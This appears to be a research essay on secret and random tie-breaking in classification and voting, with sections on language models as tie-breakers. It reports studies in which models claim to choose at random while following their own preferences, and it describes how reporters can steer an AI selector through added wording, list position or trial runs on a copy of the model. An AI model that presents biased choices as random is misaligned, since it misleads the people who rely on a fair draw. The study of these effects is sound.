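*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm, such as a bank, that uses a formula to approve or deny applicants. Applicants can change their data with some effort or expense, for example by holding more credit cards. The firm expects this and sets a higher bar for approval. If the formula is secret, applicants estimate it from the results of people they know. In Germany, volunteers collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the firm's error rate when the formula is secret minus its error rate when it is public.

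If a bank keeps its bar for loans secret, a small underestimate by applicants can lead it to reject most of those who would repay. Suppose applicants with a true score above 0 would repay, and anyone will raise her score by up to 2 points to get a loan. If the bank sets the bar at 2 and publishes it, exactly those who would repay reach it. If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 1.9, those with true scores between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 leave theirs unchanged, so the bank rejects them all. If true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, these applicants make up about 48% of the total and 95% of those who would repay. Overestimating the bar does less damage. If applicants believe it is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 wrongly give up, about 4% of the total, although those who raise their scores to 2.1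 put in more effort than they need to.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result depends on secrecy would be approved under a public formula and denied under a secret one. Secrecy therefore corrects a mistake only when it denies someone the public formula would have wrongly approved, and there can't be more of these people than the public formula's total errors. So if secrecy changes the result for a share of applicants more than twice the public formula's error rate, it must create more mistakes than it removes. Below that level, secrecy can increase or reduce the total number of mistakes, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which it made the firm more accurate.

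In a test on about 20,000 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when they had 4,096. With few examples, the lender turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public formula would have approved. Poorly connected people suffer most because they see fewer results. One applicant would have qualified without changing anything, but the lender had denied nearly everyone she knew, so she altered her data and lost the loan.

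The damage to both sides in the loan example has no direct counterpart in voting. Voting organizers don't usually set a stricter standard because they expect people to misreport, so an honest reporter doesn't fail merely because she didn't try to game the tie-breaker. But unequal learning also occurs in voting, because a reporter who has seen more past ties, or knows people who have, can better guess the tie-breaking order.

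### An operator who chooses after seeing the reports

A secret order also gives power to whoever keeps it. In a three-way tie, the operator can elect any of the three options and claim that it came first. Two of the six possible orders are consistent with each claim, and nobody else can tell which order she wrote down, or whether she wrote one down at all.

*How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh, 2013) studies a chair who knows all the votes and breaks ties to elect her preferred option. Under rules such as plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximin, where she breaks a single tie at the end, the task is trivial because she can elect any option in the choice set and no other.

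Her influence can reach further under rules that eliminate options in rounds. Suppose that ten reporters vote under a version of Hare's rule that removes one option at a time:

- four rank the options a, b, c
- three rank them b, c, a
- three rank them c, a, b.

Options b and c tie for the fewest first places. If the chair removes c, its three supporters move to a, which wins by seven to three. If she removes b, its supporters move to c, which wins by six to four. Her choice between b and c therefore decides whether a or c wins. With three options, anyone can work out on paper how to break the tie, but Mattei and colleagues show that with many options and many such ties, this is NP-hard under the rules of Hare, Baldwin and Coombs.

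Some tie-breakers hold this power openly. Mattei and colleagues count 244 tie-breaking votes by vice presidents in the US Senate, 29 of them by John Adams, and everyone could see who decided those votes. A chair who uses a secret order to break ties has the same power, but the result looks like luck. She also has it if the rules don't say how to break ties, because she can then propose whichever method favours her option.

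If the organizers reuse the order, past results limit what the operator can claim. Once a has beaten c in a tie, she can't later say that c ranks above a. But reporters can also learn the order from the records they would use to check her.

### Committing to an order in advance

An operator who wants to keep the tie-breaking order secret can at least use a *commitment scheme* to prove that she did not change it. The scheme works like a sealed envelope that she hands over before the vote. A simple version uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse or produce from a different text.

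1. Before the vote opens, the operator draws an order at random, adds a long random string to it, and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. Reporters submit their rankings, and the operator closes the vote.
3. She publishes the order and the random string. Anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the published code.

The random string keeps the order hidden. Without it, an observer could hash all 120 orders of five options and see which one matched.

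A commitment prevents the operator from switching orders after she has seen the reports, but she can still choose the order instead of drawing it at random, or tell a friend what it is while people are still voting. She could also refuse to reveal the order if she disliked the result, so the rules need to cover that case. Once she has revealed it, she needs a new one for the next vote.

### Drawing after the deadline

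It is better to draw the tie-breaker after the reports are in, because until then there is nothing to leak or work out. In the example with t at 0.4, the best-informed reporter then expects 0.467 from honesty and 0.4 from lying, like everyone else. The draw removes only the advantage of knowing the tie-breaker, so a misreport that benefits the reporter under an announced lottery still does.

The draw is trustworthy only if no interested party can control it. One method is to have several parties make the draw together. Suppose a, b and c are tied, and the organizers number them 0, 1 and 2.

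1. Each party secretly picks 0, 1 or 2 at random and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When all the commitments are in, each party reveals its number.
3. The organizers add the numbers, divide the total by three and take the remainder. If the numbers are 2, 0 and 2, the total is 4, the remainder is 1, and b wins.

The draw is fair if even one party picks its number at random and keeps it secret, because that number makes each remainder equally likely, whatever the other numbers add up to. Without the commitments, the last party to announce its number could pick the winner.

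The last party to reveal can still influence the draw, because it already knows the result and can refuse to open its commitment. If the rules simply leave out missing numbers, it can commit to 1 and then choose between the result with its number and the result without it. In a three-way draw, one of those two results will be its favourite two times out of three, compared with one in three if the draw were fair. The organizers can discourage this by penalizing silence, but the penalty has to be worth more to that party than the decision.

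They can avoid the problem by using a public source that none of the parties controls, such as a national lottery or a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule.

1. Before the vote, the organizers announce the source, the date and time of the number they will use, the numbering of the options, and the formula that turns the number into a winner.
2. They close the vote and publish the tied options, along with either the reports or a commitment to them.
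3. When the source publishes its number, anyone can apply the formula and find the winner.

If the organizers choose the formula or the numbering after the draw, they can choose the winner. They must also fix the record of reports before the draw, because otherwise they could undo a tie whose result they dislike by accepting or discarding a report. The formula can also introduce a bias. If they divide a single digit from 0 to 9 by three and use the remainder to choose among three options, four digits leave a remainder of 0 and only three leave each of the others, so the first option wins 40% of the time. They can remove this bias by ignoring the digit 9 and waiting for another, or make it negligible by using a much longer number.

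New York's waitlists show why outsiders should be able to check a draw. The city had announced that applicants would receive a new random number for every waitlist. Parents began to doubt this after comparing their children's positions. Marian reports that the education department confirmed in July 2022 that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools. Children with bad numbers in the main match had therefore gone to the back of the queue a second time. If the city had used a public source of randomness and a published formula, any parent could have spotted the omission immediately.

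However, if the organizers publish the full record of rankings, reporters learn one another's preferences, and not knowing these is often what keeps them from misreporting in the next vote. Under plurality or Borda's rule, the organizers can publish only the total scores, but outsiders then have to trust the count.

A late draw also leaves the organizer with less to tell the losers. Holliday and Pacuit note that an organizer who used a hidden rule can reveal it afterwards and show how it produced the result from the reports. After a lottery, she can explain why the tied options were ahead of the rest, but she can only say that the draw decided between them.

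## What happens when a language model breaks the tie

Unlike a lottery, a language model can give the losers a reason for its choice. The extra agent that breaks ties in the system from Yu and colleagues has to justify its answer, for example. Organizers could use a model as the selector in four ways:

- The model compares the tied options and picks the one it judges best.
- The organizers tell the model to pick one at random.
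- The organizers ask for a quick answer and rely on the randomness in how the model generates text.
- The model only reports which options are tied, and ordinary code draws the winner.

### The model's own judgement

When options a and c tie in a vote, the model may still rate one higher. If it clearly rates a above c, it will pick a every time. The tie-break then works like a secret order with a above c, except that nobody wrote the order down and the organizers may not know it.

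A secret order settles every tie with a single ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, offer some evidence that models' judgements come close to following such a ranking. They had six fairly small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, two at a time. The models almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. However, they often changed their verdict when the two texts swapped places, which a selector following a ranking would not do.

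This inconsistency can help the organizers a little. Some misreports, like the earlier one under negative plurality, are safe only if one ranking settles every tie. If the selector's choice also depends on the order of the list, a reporter can't rely on such a misreport being safe unless she can predict what the selector will choose.

### When the options are nearly equal

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. It was severe in the language models that developers first used to judge other models' answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 choose the better of two answers to 439 questions, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. The swap changed 37 of every 100 verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 from GPT-4o, the two older judges, beyond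 the changes that come from repeating a question. It changed at most 6 from any of the newer judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which most AI agents showed less position bias than people.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight still showed position bias. The swap changed 8% of the verdicts from one model, Jev, and 24% from another, Tev1.

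Averages like these understate the problem for a tie-breaker, because position matters most when the options are close in quality. Brocai and Becker sorted pairs of texts by how far apart human raters had placed them. The table shows how often four of their models kept the same verdict when the texts swapped places, for the closest and furthest quarters of pairs. It also shows how often models that changed their verdict picked whichever text came first.

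| Model | Task | Same verdict, closest pairs | Same verdict, furthest pairs | Changed verdicts that favoured the first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | readability | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | essays | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | readability | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B | essays | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | readability | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | essays | 78% | 95% | 86% |
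| Gemma-3-4B | readability | 9% | 46% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | essays | 19% | 53% | 100% |

A judge may have some reason to prefer one text even in the closest pairs. To test what models do without such a reason, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the symmetric version, neither choice is better unless a player can predict her opponent. After reasoning about the game as the player who wants to match, all six models picked the first-listed option in about 97% to 100% of cases.

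Three of the six models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B) were also among the 2026 judges whose verdicts hardly changed when Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. A model's choice can therefore depend almost entirely on position when the options are equal, even if position hardly affects it when one answer is better.

If a language model has a habit of picking the tied option listed first, it works like a public tie-breaking order for anyone who knows the habit and the list. In the five-reporter plurality election, the fifth reporter would therefore report honestly if the list were alphabetical and she knew both. If code shuffled the list after the vote, the same habit would produce a fair lottery, since each tied option would be equally likely to come first.

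*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shift towards earlier options as the number of options grows. Organizers also cannot avoid order effects by having the model score each option separately. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing only the order of the possible scores in the prompt altered the top-rated option for 15% to 41% of prompts.

An operator can also push a model's position bias in a chosen direction. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined cases in which a model's votes on two answers split evenly. In 905 of 929 such cases for a Qwen model, the votes split because the model kept choosing whichever answer came first. When the prompt stated a prior in favour of the second position, fewer ties arose this way and more arose because the model always chose whichever answer came second.

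### Descriptions, sources and speed

In the voting model from the first section, the outcome T(F(p)) depends on the reports only through the choice set. A language model that breaks the tie also reads the descriptions of the options. A reporter who writes one of those descriptions can therefore influence the tie-breaker, even if she ranks the options honestly.

A single added sentence can break a tie for an AI shopping agent. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two products with the same rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the extra sentence, even when the sentence was a neutral fact. A price difference of about 2% cancelled the effect of the neutral sentence, compared with about 13%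 for a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product.

For models that were highly sensitive to price, being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%. Position therefore acted as a tie-breaker for these models, since a slightly better offer overrode it. Two models that were largely insensitive to price, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, chose the first product even when it cost over 80% more.

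The same sentence can help with one model and hurt with another. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose it 19% of the time. In 144 attempts, Jev never chose a coffee machine that "audio experts" recommended. A reporter who wants to win a tie through wording therefore needs to know which model will read the report.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found large position effects in three models that are now about a year and a half old. They showed each model eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4 was five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When another AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer,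 that product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents that received offers from several businesses accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. If a selector behaved the same way, a reporter could also gain by submitting her favourite option early.

A language model can choose a worse option because it favours the source. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, and found that each of 12 models favoured some websites and services over others. When an item from a favoured source met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source, the models still chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. Hiding the source weakened the preference, so organizers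 could reduce it by removing names before showing the model the options.

### Telling the model to choose at random

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether telling a model to choose at random removes its preferences from the decision. The researchers first asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they told the model that a group of friends could not agree on which of two of these activities to do, and asked it to pick one completely at random.

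Most of the models favoured activities they had rated highly. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning effort. The models usually presented their choices as random, so the friends would have had no way of noticing the bias.

A source of randomness helped only if the model could not reinterpret it. With a tool that returned the current time to the microsecond, GPT-5.5 still had a correlation of 0.53, although it used the tool every time. It often decided what the number meant only after seeing it, just as a dishonest organizer might choose the formula after the draw. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14, possibly because the obvious reading is heads for the first option and tails for the second.

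Foster removed the preferences and asked models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. For an even split, the prompt named one letter and told the model to choose it half the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose that letter 63% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 84% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%. Gemini's average was close to even, but it chose the letter 35% of the time when it was listed first and 67% when it was listed second. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, even when it was supposed to win only two times in three. A model that does this could not run a random dictatorship, because it would always choose the option with the most first places.

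Showing the models their earlier choices made the totals more even but the next choice easier to guess. Five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with half for a fair coin. Anyone who saw how one of these models settled a tie between two options could therefore guess that it would pick the other option next time.

Random numbers from a model are no safer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that had to pick a number from 1 to 10 chose 7 in 97% of attempts. If organizers divided that number by three and used the remainder to choose among three tied options, the option numbered 1 would win at least 97% of the time. When the range was 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78% of attempts. With 42 forbidden, it chose 37 most often.

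Language models choose more evenly in some formats than in others. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models produced nearly uniform four-digit PINs, although several were biased when tossing a coin in one language and close to fair in another. Organizers using such a PIN to break a tie would still have to request it before the model knew which options were tied. Otherwise, the model could choose a number that favoured one of them.

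Models' claims to have chosen at random are also unreliable. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) checked such claims from two DeepSeek models in tests of social bias. Between 65% and 98% of the supposedly random answers were not random, depending on the model and dataset.

### Relying on the randomness in text generation

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws a token using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

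If the model answers with a single letter, this draw is random, but the chances depend on details of the prompt. Foster had models play the symmetric version of matching pennies without reasoning, at a temperature of 1. Changing only the letters and their order moved the chance of a given choice from 0% to 90% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 0% to 100% for Gemma 4 31B, so Gemma's choice was not random in any one version of the prompt.

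This resembles the tie-breaking weights in Karmokar and colleagues' model. Suppose reporter 3 in the three-reporter plurality election learns that a has an 80% chance of winning the three-way tie, and b and c have 10% each. By the formula in the previous section, she should name b if it is worth more than 1/9 as much to her as c. Under a uniform lottery, b would have to be worth more than half as much as c.

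Organizers can't easily correct the probabilities by raising the temperature. In Foster's tests, higher temperatures pushed choices towards an even split, but none of the three models whose temperature he varied reliably matched the probabilities he asked for at any setting. Some providers don't let users change the temperature. Reasoning before the answer also removes much of the randomness. When Gemma 4 reasoned first in versions of the game with unequal prizes, it gave the same answer in all 40 attempts for 65 of 72 prompts.

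### Letting code make the draw

If the reports are rankings, code can count them and find any tie, and the organizers can then use the late draw described in the previous section. They need a model only if it takes judgement to decide which options have equal support, for example because the reports are written comments.

But a model that should report a tie may break it instead. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models ranked lists of items and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, the models almost always chose the bundle with the better top item, even if it contained one item and the other contained 20, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. In other tasks of this kind, giving the models an explicit option to say there was not enough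 information helped, but on one task it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that option when the answer was clear.

Brocai and Becker suggest a more reliable sign of a tie. Organizers could ask the model to compare two options in both orders. If its verdict changes, the two verdicts cancel out, and code can draw the winner. This works only with a fairly consistent model. Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on about half of the pairs that people considered furthest apart, so organizers using it would often draw lots between a good option and a bad one. With a typed decision model, organizers can average the probabilities from both orders. This removes position bias but doubles the cost, which is small.

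Giving the model a random-number tool is a weaker safeguard than having code make the draw. All six of Foster's models came close to the right frequencies when they had the tool and were told what probability to use. In the game, they could choose whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions in the symmetric version, but in only 7% when one prize was larger than the others.

The table compares the four designs.

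| Design | What it most resembles | What someone with a copy of the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses its own judgement | a secret order, with position and wording deciding close cases | usually the winner |
| The model must choose at random | a secret order that looks like a lottery | the likely winner |
| The model answers quickly and sampling decides | a lottery with unequal, unannounced chances | the chances, but not the result |
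| Code draws from the tied options | a fair lottery | at most which options will tie |

Even the last design leaves all the incentives of an announced lottery in place.

### Predicting the selector with a copy

If the selector is a publicly available model, a reporter can test it on an invented tie. If it picks one of two tied options 84% of the time, the majority of three trial runs has a 93% chance of matching that option.

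An imperfect forecast is still valuable. In the previous section's example, b is worth 0.4 to reporter 3, and she considers each option equally likely to win the three-way tie. If she has a forecast that is right 84% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either of the other options, she does best to name b when the forecast is a and to be honest otherwise. This is worth 0.563 to her on average, compared with 0.467 without the forecast and 0.6 if she knew the result for certain. The forecast therefore gives her almost three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the result.

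Reporters who don't have access to the model, or don't think to try it, get none of this benefit. Foster measured a similar advantage in matching pennies by using half of a model's choices to plan against the other half. Even when the six models had a random-number tool, opponents could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of them. He notes that experience with one copy of a model could help against other copies.

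If the organizers keep the name of the model secret, reporters may try a different one. The evidence on how well this works is mixed:

- Song and colleagues found that their 12 models largely agreed on which sources to favour.
- Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and found some shared preferences, for example for technical occupations over real estate. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.
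- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a four-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset, where chance would give 33%. Accurate models agreed more often.
- Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found little agreement among nine open-weight models about flights, restaurants and products, even between different sizes of the same model. Each model was consistent with itself, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

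Lukassen and colleagues also report that when irrelevant changes reverse one judge's verdict on a prompt, they tend to reverse other judges' verdicts on it too. The correlation between typed decision models and the 2026 language models was 0.95. A reporter could therefore use almost any recent judge to find out which comparisons are easy to tip, though she would learn less about which way they will tip.

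A model's position bias often doesn't carry over to other models, later versions or other tasks. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one side by 12.5 percentage points. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The same model can also change direction between tasks, as GPT-5.4-mini did in the table above. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). When it judged summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second in 273 of the 329 cases that showed a bias.

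Someone who wants to predict a close decision needs the right version of the model and something close to the real prompt. The organizers and the company that runs the model have both. Other reporters may have the model but not the prompt, so they can predict its general tendencies better than its response to a particular list. Organizers can make prediction harder by having code shuffle the options and their labels after the vote, although code that can shuffle fairly could also pick the winner at random.

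### Reporters who help to train the model

Some people submit preferences to shape a model rather than to choose one option. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, labellers compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones the labellers preferred. A labeller who wants the model to share her tastes may exaggerate them.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever feedback the others give. A weaker version allows her to gain at most ε, as the voting rules from Birrell and Pass do. The paper proves that existing methods are not strategyproof and that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method must in the worst case produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. It also proposes a method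 based on medians that is approximately strategyproof under certain conditions.

These results do not address hidden or random tie-breaking. The definition treats training as a single step from everyone's data to a finished model, so any tie-breaker would be part of that step. To see how a tie-breaker could matter, suppose one labeller wants a model's answers to be as close as possible to 100 words long, and another wants them as close as possible to 200.

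- If the developers use the average, honest reports give 150 words. The first labeller can claim to want 0 words and get exactly 100.
- With an even number of labellers there are two middle reports, here 100 and 200. If the developers use one of them, neither labeller can gain by lying. The first labeller can only move the lower report away from 100, or push the upper one even higher.

Honesty is best whether the developers always use the lower middle report, keep their choice secret or toss a coin. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people may rank the options in any way, whereas here everyone prefers lengths closer to her ideal. Real feedback covers many qualities at once, so this protection against misreporting may not extend to it.

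Training also gives labellers a way to influence later votes. If the developers use the trained model as a selector, its preferences will settle ties between options that the labellers may never have seen. A labeller with an interest in those votes could try to sway the tie-breaker long before anyone submits a ranking.

### An experiment on hidden tie-breakers

No published study appears to test hidden or random tie-breaking in an AI system that combines preferences from reporters who have something to gain. The friends in the experiment by Betley and colleagues could not misreport. The AI voters in the benchmark from Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could, but their prompts included the tie-breaking order.

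An experiment could combine the two approaches:

1. Give people or AI models the role of reporter 3 in the three-reporter election, with b worth 0.4, and pay them according to the winner. Tell them the other reports.
2. Assign each of them at random to a public order, a secret order or one of the four designs with a language model.
3. Let some participants try the selector in advance. Give others a different model, an older version or nothing.
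4. Record how often they misreport, how much they gain and how much the other reporters lose.

If code makes the draw, participants should report honestly whether or not they can try the model. If the model uses its own judgement, participants with a copy of it should name b when the copy picks a. If they do so more often than participants without a copy, that would show that secrecy favours insiders. The experimenters should also include the five-reporter election, in which abandoning d is safe under every hidden order. Participants who stay honest there may not have understood the task, or may dislike lying.

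To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misreporting from 50% to 60%, the experimenters would need about 390 independent decisions in each group. These decisions would be cheap to collect from AI reporters, but repeated answers from one model to the same prompt are hardly independent, so the experimenters would need many different elections and several models.
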